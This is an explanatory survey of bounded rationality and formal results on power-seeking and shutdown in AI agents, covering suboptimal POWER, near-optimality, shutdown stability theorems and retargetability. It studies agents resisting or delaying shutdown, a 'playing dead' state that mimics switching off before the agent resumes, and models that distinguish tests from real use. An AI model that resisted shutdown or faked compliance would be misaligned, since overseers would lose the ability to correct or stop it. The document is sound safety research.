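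The classical theory assumes that people know all their options, can work out the consequences and can compare them on a single scale. Simon assumed instead that people have to search for options. They form an aspiration level, which is how good an option they think they should find, and take the first one that meets it. He called this satisficing. Aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. In principle, one could calculate exactly when to stop searching, but that requires estimating how much further search would improve the choice and how much time and effort it would take, in a situation that is already too complicated.

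Simon pointed out that one can also simplify a problem and solve the simplified version exactly. In work on how companies should smooth their production, he and his colleagues assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best decision rule easy to compute. The rule was optimal for the simplified company but at best satisfactory for a real one. Likewise, if a robot follows an optimal policy for an MDP that leaves out most of its surroundings, that policy is at best satisfactory in the real world.

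### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, thought that Simon's work described real decision-makers well but gave no general method for designing them. They distinguish four standards that a designer might aim for:

- Perfect rationality: the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. It need not know everything, but it must compute instantly.
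- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually arrives at the action that was best when it started to think. A chess program might find the right move but take $10^{50}$ times too long.
- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent carries out the best combination of computation and action. But working out which computations are worthwhile also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.
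- Bounded optimality: the agent's program does at least as well as any other program that its machine could run.

Russell and Subramanian prefer bounded optimality because designers control programs, not individual actions or computations. They define a bounded-optimal program for a machine $M$ as

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$, averaged over the environments $\mathbf{E}$ that the agent might face. The machine can execute only a limited number of instructions per time step, and the environment keeps changing while the program runs. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of a step, the agent may do nothing on that step.

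A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules, including the time limit. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists, although finding it may be infeasible.

The definition also avoids a problem with metalevel rationality. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent that tries to weigh the costs of its own thinking faces a new optimisation problem, which has its own costs, and so on without end. With bounded optimality, the designer optimises the program beforehand and the agent just runs it.

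We can't always predict what a bounded-optimal agent will do by adding random mistakes to the behaviour of an optimal one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a fixed number of rounds and have unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is constant betrayal. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem that if both players have little enough memory relative to the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

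### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their zip codes. A larger neural network reads more accurately but takes longer, and letters arrive at unpredictable times. The machine's program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

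Three decision rules from the paper, treated here as networks, show how this works. Network A takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2 on average, B takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the machine scores nothing if no network finishes before it arrives.

| Program | Networks finish after | Average score |
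|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.16 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.25 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 2 and 7 seconds | 0.25 |
| A, then C | 2 and 9 seconds | 0.21 |

For "A, then B", the machine has to use A's answer 50% of the time and B's answer 30% of the time, so the average is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which no other sequence exceeds.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 networks. At six letters a minute, the machine's best rate, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. When a letter arrived early, the sorter could fall back on an answer from one of the short networks. About a trillion sequences can be drawn from the 40 networks in order of accuracy, but the paper's algorithm finds the best one in roughly a million operations.

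This proves bounded optimality only within a small set of programs, the sequences of the given networks. A different kind of program might sort letters better on the same chip. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that their agents are very simple and that strict bounded optimality will probably be hard to achieve when designers can choose from more kinds of program.

### Near-optimality, satisficing and error

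If computing took no time, the machine could use network C for every letter and score 0.7. The bounded-optimal programs score 0.25, so they are near-optimal only if we allow an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. We could therefore learn little about this agent from a theorem about near-optimal agents.

A near-optimal program need not be bounded-optimal either. In the corridor, an agent that moves down with probability 0.9 is within 0.12 of the optimum. But almost any computer could run a program that always moves down, so the agent's program is not the best one its machine can run.

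Satisficing may or may not be the best way for a given machine to choose. Suppose the mail sorter runs its networks from least to most accurate and stops when one meets its aspiration level. If that level is 0.2, it stops after A and scores 0.16. If the level is 0.5, it goes on to B and scores 0.25, which is bounded-optimal. Simon suggested that aspiration levels that adapt to experience might, in the long run, lead to optimal choices once the effort of searching is counted.

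A bounded-optimal sorter still sends many letters to the wrong bin. These mistakes don't show that it is badly designed, because any program that avoided them would do no better overall. But a designer who chose C because it is the most accurate network would be making an avoidable error, since the same machine could score 0.25 instead of 0.21. An observer would need to know what else the machine could have run to tell the two cases apart.

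### Allowing for a faster machine

The bounded-optimal program can change with small details of the hardware. If the mail sorter ran four times as fast, its best programs would score about 0.58, while the two best programs for the slower machine would score only 0.44.

Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. Program $l$ meets the standard if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

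$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0,$$

where $kM$ is a version of $M$ that is $k$ times faster. In other words, the program would match any rival in sufficiently complex environments if it had a machine faster by some fixed factor.

Computer scientists ignore constant factors for similar reasons when they compare algorithms. These factors depend on the processor and on small programming tricks, while how running time grows with problem size usually does not. In ordinary complexity theory, giving a program a faster machine is equivalent to giving it more time. The two differ here because the next letter arrives whether or not the program has finished, and because a program may control when it stops computing.

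Under the looser standard, one program can work for any deadline. It runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. With the three networks, it does nothing at first, then runs A, A again and C. On a machine four times as fast as the original, C finishes after 2.75 seconds and the average score is about 0.55.

A machine four times as fast is enough in general. Suppose a rival program needs $t$ seconds to reach its answer. Because the deadlines double, the first one that is long enough is less than $2t$ seconds. The procedures up to and including that one take less than $4t$ seconds in total, so the faster machine completes them within $t$ seconds.

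The guarantee puts little constraint on how well the program performs on its actual machine. On the original mail sorter, C would finish after 11 seconds, too late to be useful, and the program would score only 0.16. Russell and Subramanian would accept such a program as a good design unless $k$ were enormous, but a user who cannot buy a faster machine may not.

### Putting a price on deliberation

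Ortega and colleagues describe limited agents without referring to machines or programs. They assume that an agent has a default distribution $Q$, the probabilities with which it would choose each option without further thought. Deliberation changes these to new probabilities $P$, and a larger change costs more. The agent chooses $P$ to maximise

$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

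The first term is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P$ from $Q$, multiplied by a price of $1/\beta$. The solution is

$$P(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} Q(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}}.$$

When $\beta$ is 0, the agent keeps to its default. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches a perfect maximiser.

Suppose an agent has two options, worth 1 and 0, and is equally likely to choose either by default. After deliberating, it chooses the better one with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)$, which is about 73% for $\beta = 1$ and 99% for $\beta = 5$. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty for choosing the better option with certainty would be about 0.69. That would leave only 0.31, less than the 0.5 the agent can expect without deliberating. Choosing the better option 73% of the time leaves 0.62, the most the agent can achieve.

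The stakes matter as much as $\beta$, because the formula multiplies the two. An agent with $\beta = 1$ also chooses correctly 99% of the time if the better option is worth 5 instead of 1. A strong default can outweigh a clear difference in value. If the agent would normally choose the better option only 1% of the time, and that option is again worth 1, the agent chooses it about 3% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 60% with $\beta = 5$.

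An agent can choose with these probabilities by a kind of random satisficing. It draws an option from its default distribution and accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U(x) - U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the utility of the best option. If it rejects the option, it draws again. With $\beta = 1$, it always accepts the option worth 1 and accepts the other about 37% of the time. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that the number of options the agent had to inspect grew roughly in proportion to $\beta$. That number depends on how common good options are, not on the total number of options.

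This model is simpler than Russell and Subramanian's but further from real computers. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how its information cost relates to running time or memory. In Savage's bet, for example, moving from an even guess to certainty about whether a digit of $\pi$ is odd takes one bit of information whether it is the tenth digit or the trillionth, but the trillionth takes far more computation. The model may still describe an agent's choices well, but $\beta$ has to be estimated from those choices and can't be calculated from the agent's hardware.

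### Why trained networks may fall short

Training may not find the best program that the hardware can run, so the machine's limits may not be all that keeps an agent from being optimal. Developers usually choose a network's architecture before training, which rules out most of the programs that the machine could run. Even within one architecture, training tries very few possibilities. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and a training run of a million steps visits about a million of them. Each step moves in a direction that seems to improve performance, so the search is far better than random. It can still end at a setting that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would work better, and it often stops earlier because time or money runs out.

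Russell and Subramanian consider what happens when a mail sorter has to learn its networks from experience. The learned networks may be worse than others that run in the same time, and the designer may also misjudge how accurate they are and put them in the wrong sequence. If each network is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for its running time, and each estimate of accuracy is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the bounded optimum by at most

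$$\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q.$$

With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, for example, the loss is at most 0.04. But this result requires a learning method that reliably comes close to the best network of a given size. Such methods exist for some restricted kinds of rule, while standard neural network training has no such guarantee.

Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, compare bounded optimality with the best predictor that a learning system can represent. That predictor may be wrong about particular cases, but it does best on average among those available. They also discuss tools that automatically choose a learning algorithm and its settings. These tools search a wider range of programs than ordinary training does. Their impression is that existing tools do not use their limited time in a provably optimal way.

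A trained agent can therefore do badly because its machine is too slow or because training missed a better program. More training on the same hardware might fix the second problem, so an agent's current performance does not show the limit of what its machine could do.

### Options an agent cannot use

The standard definition of POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every reward function. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues admit that this sometimes gives strange results. For example, some policy chooses the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

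They therefore define a version of POWER for agents that may not be optimal. Let $\text{pol}(R,\gamma)$ be the policy that the agent would actually use if its reward function were $R$, roughly the best policy it knows about. For $\gamma$ below 1, its suboptimal POWER in state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\Big],$$

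where $s'$ is the state that the agent's first action leads to. The average is over reward functions drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and over chance.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has five end states, two on the left and three on the right. The agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ possible actions. From the starting state, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to each end state. On the right, one action leads to the first end state, one to the second, and all the others to the third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will quickly find three of the five end states but has practically no chance of finding the other two.

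If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent cares only about where it ends up, its POWER at the start depends on what it knows:

| What the agent can do | Average reward |
|---|---|
| act at random | 0.50 |
| choose the best of the three end states it can find | 0.75 |
| choose the best of all five | 0.83 |

The agent can therefore gain power by improving its own policy, without changing anything in its environment. A faster processor or a better planning method could have the same effect.

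The agent's limits also change which direction gives it more power. An optimal agent has a POWER of 0.75 on the right, where it can choose among three end states, and 0.67 on the left. An agent that doesn't know about the two hidden actions has only 0.50 on the right, because it always ends up in the same place, but still has 0.67 on the left. Going left therefore increases the power this agent can use, even though it reduces power by the standard definition.

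The swapping argument behind the power-seeking theorems applies here because the right-hand side contains a copy of the left-hand side's options. An agent's limits complicate this argument, because swapping the rewards gives the agent a new goal, and a limited agent may be unable to find the policy that goal requires. Turner and colleagues do not prove that limited agents tend to seek suboptimal POWER, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the original tendencies to a wide range of decision procedures that are not optimal.

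How much an agent would lose by being switched off also depends on its skill. In the eight-state environment with uniform rewards, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 at R1 and 1/2 at Off. If the agent picks the better of R1 and R2 only three times out of four, whatever the rewards are, its suboptimal POWER at R1 is about 0.58. If it picks at random, its suboptimal POWER at R1 falls to 1/2, the same as at Off, so staying switched on gives it no advantage on average.

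## Why near-optimal reward does not fix behaviour

Limited observations, data and hardware make it hard to guarantee a near-optimal policy. But even if we know an agent's return is near-optimal, we may still know little about what it will do when someone tries to switch it off.

Suppose a choice about shutdown arises once in every 1,000 episodes, and the wrong choice lowers the agent's return by at most 1. "Wrong" here means worse by the agent's own reward function, so the wrong choice could be either resisting shutdown or accepting it. A policy that always chooses wrongly there, but is optimal everywhere else, has an average return within 0.001 of optimal. If returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 1, a tester comparing returns would need about 8 million episodes of each policy to detect a difference of 0.001 at two standard errors. A tester who looked at the agent's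 actions instead would probably notice the wrong choices within a few thousand episodes.

Now suppose that from some state, staying on is worth 50 and shutting down is worth 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these are the values if the agent earns 0.5 per step while it runs and 0.01 per step once it is off. Shutting down loses 49, so a deterministic policy within 10 of optimal from that state must stay on, and a stochastic one can shut down with probability at most 10/49, or about 20%.

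### How often a choice arises and how much it matters

Both cases follow from a standard result called the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard and to Kakade and Langford. When we compare a policy $\pi$ with an optimal one, the lemma gives

$$J^* - J^{\pi} = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\Big[V^*(s) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^*(s,a)\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the shortfall in expected return over an episode. On the right, $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected number of times that the agent visits state $s$, and the bracket is what its choice there costs on average, assuming it acts optimally afterwards. No term can be negative, so the cost of mistakes in any one state can't exceed the total shortfall. For a choice between two actions, this means

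$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\text{visits per episode} \times \text{value gap}}.$$

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, near-optimality puts no limit on how often the agent chooses wrongly.

| The choice arises | Value gap | $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible chance of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| once per episode | 49 | 10 | 20% |
| once in 10 episodes | 49 | 10 | no limit |
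| once in 1,000 episodes | 49 | 0.01 | 20% |
| once in 1,000 episodes | 1 | 0.001 | no limit |

If the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from every state, we can measure the lost reward starting from the state in question, so it no longer matters how rarely the agent gets there. But this stricter condition is much harder to establish, and the error bounds for learned policies are often too loose to help.

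The value gap also depends on whether the agent can reverse its decision later. If the rewards in the second case are swapped, so that the agent earns 0.01 per step while it runs and 0.5 per step once it is off, shutting down at once is worth 50. Staying on for one more step loses only 0.49, because the agent can still shut down on the next. A policy that shuts down with a probability of 4% on each step takes 25 steps on average and loses only about 9.5. So an agent within 10 of optimal can delay shutdown for many steps even though its reward function strongly favours shutdown. When the reward function favours staying on, a single decision to shut down loses the full 49.

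### Near-optimal versions of the power-seeking theorems

Turner extends the power-seeking theorems to near-optimal policies in an appendix to his thesis. He measures the shortfall from optimal reward as a discounted average per step, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ means losing a tenth of a unit of reward per step.

One of his results bounds suboptimal POWER, the power that an agent can use given its limits. If the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for every reward function, its suboptimal POWER in any state is at most $\varepsilon$ below standard POWER, and never above it. In the eight-state environment with uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 at R1 and 1/2 at Off. The agent's limits can lower the first figure by at most $\varepsilon$ and can't raise the second, so the agent still has more usable power at R1 for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/6. That margin is large, but it would be close to zero if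 the two states had nearly equal POWER.

The result about what agents choose is less informative. Turner considers the probability that at least one near-optimal policy takes a given action. He proves that if one action leads to more POWER than another and is also more likely to be optimal, both remain true for some $\varepsilon$ above zero. The proof doesn't establish how large this $\varepsilon$ is.

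A small example shows what happens as $\varepsilon$ grows. An agent can go to Off, A or B and must then stay there for ever. The three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For each $\varepsilon$, we can calculate how often a near-optimal policy could switch off, stay on by going to A or B, or do either:

| $\varepsilon$ | Switching off is near-optimal | Staying on is near-optimal | Both are near-optimal |
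|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 76% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 96% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For every $\varepsilon$ below 1, staying on is near-optimal for more reward functions than switching off is, but this becomes less useful for predicting the agent's choice as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, both choices are near-optimal for three quarters of reward functions, so something other than reward must determine which one the agent makes. If the agent switches off whenever doing so is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, it switches off for more than half of reward functions once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.17.

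Turner points out that his theorems concern only whether near-optimal power-seeking policies exist, and that a tie-breaking rule could make an agent seek power less often. He also warns that the permitted $\varepsilon$ "may be extremely small" and doubts that these results are of much practical interest.

### Whether an agent that shuts down in tests will do so elsewhere

Near-optimality might still help with the more modest task of predicting whether an agent that reliably shuts down in one environment will also do so in a slightly different one. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, prove that it will under certain conditions. They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can never leave. They use near-optimal policies to model highly capable agents, but think that near-optimality for real-world goals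 is "extremely unlikely to ever be achieved". They consider it a possible target in constrained settings, such as chess or Diplomacy.

To measure how similar two environments are, Gunter and colleagues use a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big[c_R\,\big|R_1(s_1,a)-R_2(s_2,a)\big| + c_T\,W_d\big(P_1(s_1,a),\,P_2(s_2,a)\big)\Big].$$

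The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to 1. $W_d$ is the smallest average distance that we would have to move probability to turn one of the two distributions over next states into the other.

For example, let $c_R$ be 0.1 and $c_T$ be 0.9. Two states that the agent can't leave, one with a reward of 0.5 per step and the other 0.7, are 0.2 apart. Two earlier states with equal rewards, one leading to each of these states, are $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ apart. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

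The theorem assumes an environment where every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal reaches a safe state in at most $N$ expected steps, wherever it starts. In any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal then does so in at most $N + 1$ expected steps. In the example with reversed rewards, if the agent has only one running state, every policy within 10 of optimal shuts down within 27 steps on average. In a similar enough environment, every policy within 5 of optimal would shut down within 28 steps on average.

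The starting condition is demanding because it must hold for every near-optimal policy. It fails whenever the reward function makes staying on indefinitely the best choice, as in the example where staying on is worth 50. The theorem can only extend a tendency to shut down that is already known.

Gunter and colleagues list several other limitations:

- "Sufficiently similar" may mean extremely similar, so the theorem may not cover the changes that developers care about.
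- The agent may resist shutdown or do harm before it finally shuts down.
- Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step barely changes an environment, but guarantees shutdown within a million steps on average. Few people would call that safe.
- The metric is expensive to compute. For two environments with 1,000 states and ten actions each, the worst-case running time is on the order of $10^{17}$ operations or more.

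Partial observability adds another difficulty, because the proofs compare the agent's return with the best return in the underlying MDP even when the agent cannot see the state. In the tiger problem, even the best policy for an agent with imperfect hearing is far from optimal by this standard. Gunter and colleagues suggest applying the theorem instead to a belief MDP with rounded probabilities, but they acknowledge that this can require a huge number of states, which makes near-optimality extremely hard to prove.

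### Playing dead

The theorem also requires the safe states to be isolated, meaning that no unsafe state closely resembles a safe one. Without this condition, the theorem is false.

The counterexample begins with an environment in which every near-optimal policy soon shuts down. Gunter and colleagues then add a "playing dead" state and redirect every route to shutdown into it. In this state, the agent earns almost nothing and almost always stays put, as it would if it were off. But one action gives it a small chance of returning to a state where it can earn more. If that chance is one in 1,000, the agent stays put for about 1,000 steps on average and then resumes its activities.

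With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the playing-dead state is at most about 0.01 away from true shutdown on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller chance of escape brings them even closer. So the environments can be almost identical by the metric, even though the agent always shuts down in one and never does in the other. Gunter and colleagues compare this with computational evolution experiments in which digital organisms played dead.

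The counterexample shows that an environment can pass a strict similarity test and still lack a working off switch, so developers would have to check separately that "off" is permanent. It doesn't show that an agent would prefer playing dead to real shutdown, because real shutdown is impossible in the altered environment.

### Fixed policies such as language models

Gunter and colleagues prove a separate result for policies that need not be near-optimal for any reward function, and they apply it to language models. Each state combines the model's internal representation of its input with facts about the world that the model can't observe. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, the model can produce. The policy is the model, which stays fixed while the environment changes. Safety is now defined as the probability that the agent eventually shuts down, so a small chance of failure no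 longer rules out the result.

The main condition is that the model's output probabilities change at a limited rate as its internal representation changes. A small enough change to the environment can then lower the probability of shutdown only by a limited amount, which depends on how long the agent tends to keep running. Suppose there is a single safe state and, in the long run, the agent has a 90% chance of still running after each further step. The probability of shutdown can then fall by at most 110 times the size of the change. If the chance is 99%, the factor is 10,100, so a change of size 0.001 could be enough to make the guarantee worthless.

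This result is easier to use than the one for near-optimal agents, because developers can run the model many times in a sandbox and count how often it shuts down, without knowing its goals. But the guarantee may weaken as models improve. A more capable model can better distinguish a test from real use, which moves its internal representations of the two further apart. Gunter and colleagues note that developers could at least measure that distance.

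### What competence does imply

Many different policies can be near-optimal for one reward function, but an agent that is near-optimal for a wide range of goals must have knowledge of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent's choices encode the environment's transition probabilities, provided the agent sees the full state and chooses deterministically.

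Their method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a box on 30% of attempts. The robot must make 100 attempts, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: picking up at most $k$ boxes, or picking up more than $k$. A competent robot chooses "more than" when $k$ is 10 and "at most" when $k$ is 50. We can vary $k$, find where the robot switches, and work out that the gripper succeeds about 30% of the time, without watching it pick up anything.

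Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result in February 2026 to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state. An agent is competent, by the definition used there, if for every goal in a given set and every starting state $s$,

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}, s) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}\Pr(\text{success} \mid \pi, s).$$

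With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible policy. The set includes goals that require long sequences of steps, which allow more precise estimates. For agents that choose at random, $\delta$ must be below 1/2, because otherwise an agent could decide every bet by coin toss and still count as competent, and we could infer nothing from its choices.

The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the bets have no time limit. After committing itself, the agent can act at random until it happens to have made all the required attempts. It can do this without knowing where it is, although it still needs to know which outcome is more likely.

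The result depends on goals that refer to true states, which the agent can achieve without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes says the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

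Two other limits matter for shutdown. First, both papers assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out an Off state that it can never leave. Second, a competent agent may know little about rare events. For an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of up to 101 steps, the error bound from Richens and colleagues is about 0.07 for an event with a probability of 0.3. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so a competent agent could treat the event as impossible.

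The requirement to be competent at every goal may be stronger than necessary. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average, and uses bets about future observations instead of true states. Even an optimal agent's choices on simple yes-or-no bets don't generally reveal the exact probabilities of those observations. But the agent must remember whatever it needs to tell good bets from bad ones. Suppose an event has a probability of 80% after one history and 20% after another. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must bet the same way after both. Averaged over the two, its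 chance of winning is 50% however it bets, which is 37.5% below the best achievable chance of 80%.

Nayebi stresses that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. An agent could therefore do well on thousands of tasks without knowing what its off switch does, if none of those tasks depended on it. An agent that knew exactly what the switch did could still make either choice if the opportunity arose once in 1,000 episodes and the worse option reduced return by at most 1 unit.

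## Retargetability: power-seeking without optimality

We can infer so little from near-optimal return about how an agent responds to shutdown that a theorem would be more useful if it did not depend on how close to optimal the agent is. Turner and Tadepalli prove such a theorem, based on a property they call retargetability. An agent is retargetable if changing an input to its decision procedure, such as its reward function, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. An agent can have this property even if it makes terrible decisions.

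### Three endings for Pac-Man

In a simplified game of Pac-Man, going left leads to a ghost and immediate death, while going right lets the player finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, in some order, and picks the best. There are six possible arrangements:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Choice | How to get this arrangement |
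|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | swap death and cherry in the first row |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | swap death and apple in the first row |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | swap death and cherry in the fourth row |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | swap death and apple in the fourth row |

Death is best in two arrangements. In each, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes the agent survive, and the four swaps give four different arrangements. So survival is best twice as often as death.

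The earlier theorems used swaps like these for optimal agents, but the argument only requires that the swap change the agent's choice. An agent that picks the worst outcome dies only when death is worth 0, which is again two arrangements out of six.

### The general result

Let $A$ be the smaller set of outcomes, here just death, and $B$ the larger set. Let $\theta$ be the input that we can vary, and $p(A \mid \theta)$ the probability that the procedure ends up in $A$. A procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ reverses every preference for $A$:

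$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; p(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < p(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

Because $\phi$ maps different inputs to different inputs, at least as many inputs in each orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$. For the agent that picks the best outcome, no permutation can turn every arrangement that favours survival into a different one that favours death, because four arrangements favour survival and only two favour death.

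A procedure is $n$-retargetable if there are $n$ permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Each of them reverses every preference for $A$.
2. The inputs they produce are all allowed, meaning that they belong to the set of inputs under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same input, even if they start from different ones.

The proof is short. Let $O_A$ be the inputs in an orbit that favour $A$, and $O_B$ those that favour $B$. Each permutation turns $O_A$ into an equally large set of inputs that favour $B$, and these $n$ sets don't overlap. Therefore

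$$|O_B| \;\ge\; \Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i\cdot O_A\Big| \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_i\cdot O_A| \;=\; n\,|O_A|.$$

Turner and Tadepalli show with an example why the third condition is necessary. In it, a strange rule favours death in the first row of the table and in the last two. Swapping death with either fruit reverses the choice every time, but the six swaps produce only three different arrangements, so the split is three to three instead of two to one.

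Turner and colleagues had proved only that at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as the smaller one. They conjectured that a much larger set would create a stronger tendency, and the new theorem confirms this. If going right offers 500 copies of the options on the left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions in each orbit.

### Which decision procedures qualify

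The next table gives the probability that various agents survive. Each column of percentages covers two arrangements, because the fruits can have the two remaining utilities in either order.

| The agent picks ... | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Retargetable from death to survival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| the worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% | yes |
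| each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{\text{utility}}$ | 0.7% | 99.3% | nearly 100% | yes |
| at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | yes |
| at random among all outcomes | 67% | 67% | 67% | yes |
| death, always | 0% | 0% | 0% | no |

The first five procedures depend only on the expected utilities of their options. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every such procedure is $n$-to-one in favour of the larger set of options, provided that the larger set contains $n$ copies of the smaller one and the swaps only rearrange the available options. Suppose such a procedure chooses death 80% of the time when death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. If death and the cherry trade utilities, it must choose the cherry 80% of the time, because it has no other way to tell them apart.

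Because of the same symmetry, each of these five agents dies exactly one time in three, averaged over the six arrangements. How well an agent chooses affects which arrangements lead to its death, but not how often it dies overall.

A satisficer, which accepts any good enough outcome, can still tend to seek power. The fourth agent in the table is a satisficer, and death is never more likely than survival in its arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli write that survival is strictly more likely in two thirds of them, but their own figures show one third, with the two equally likely in the rest. The theorem still holds because it ignores ties.

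However, this result depends on how the agent satisfices. The satisficer in the table picks at random from all the acceptable outcomes, while Simon's takes the first one it finds. If Simon's satisficer always considers death first and has a threshold of 3, it dies in four of the six arrangements. It isn't retargetable from death to survival, because its choice depends on the order of its search as well as on the utilities.

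A strong default can have the same effect. If the limited agent of Ortega and colleagues has $\beta = 0.1$ and would choose death 98% of the time without deliberating, it chooses death at least 95% of the time in every arrangement. Turner and Tadepalli also consider quantilisers, which pick at random from the best fraction of a default distribution. They prove the result when the default gives every option the same probability, and conjecture that it also holds when the default makes every option in the larger set at least as likely as any in the smaller one.

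So far the agents have known what their options are worth. A bandit learner has to find out by trying them. Turner and Tadepalli's version has five actions and 100 trials. On most trials it takes the action that looks best, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it explores. Rewards aren't random, so one try reveals an action's exact worth. After training, the learner picks the best action with probability at least

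$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{100},$$

which is 92% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Let $A$ contain one of the actions and $B$ the other four. If the first action has the highest reward, the learner will very probably choose it. Swapping that reward with any of the other four makes the learner choose from $B$ instead, so it is 4-retargetable.

The argument requires enough exploration. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound is only 22%, which is too low to show that a swap would change the choice. A learner that never explores can get stuck. If all its estimates start at 0, it tries the first action first, and every reward is positive, then it never tries anything else, so changing the rewards has no effect on its choice.

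### What "seek" means here

The random chooser meets the definition trivially. The definition requires swaps to reverse every preference for death, and this agent has none. A machine that always chose the cherry would qualify for the same reason, although nobody could redirect it to anything else.

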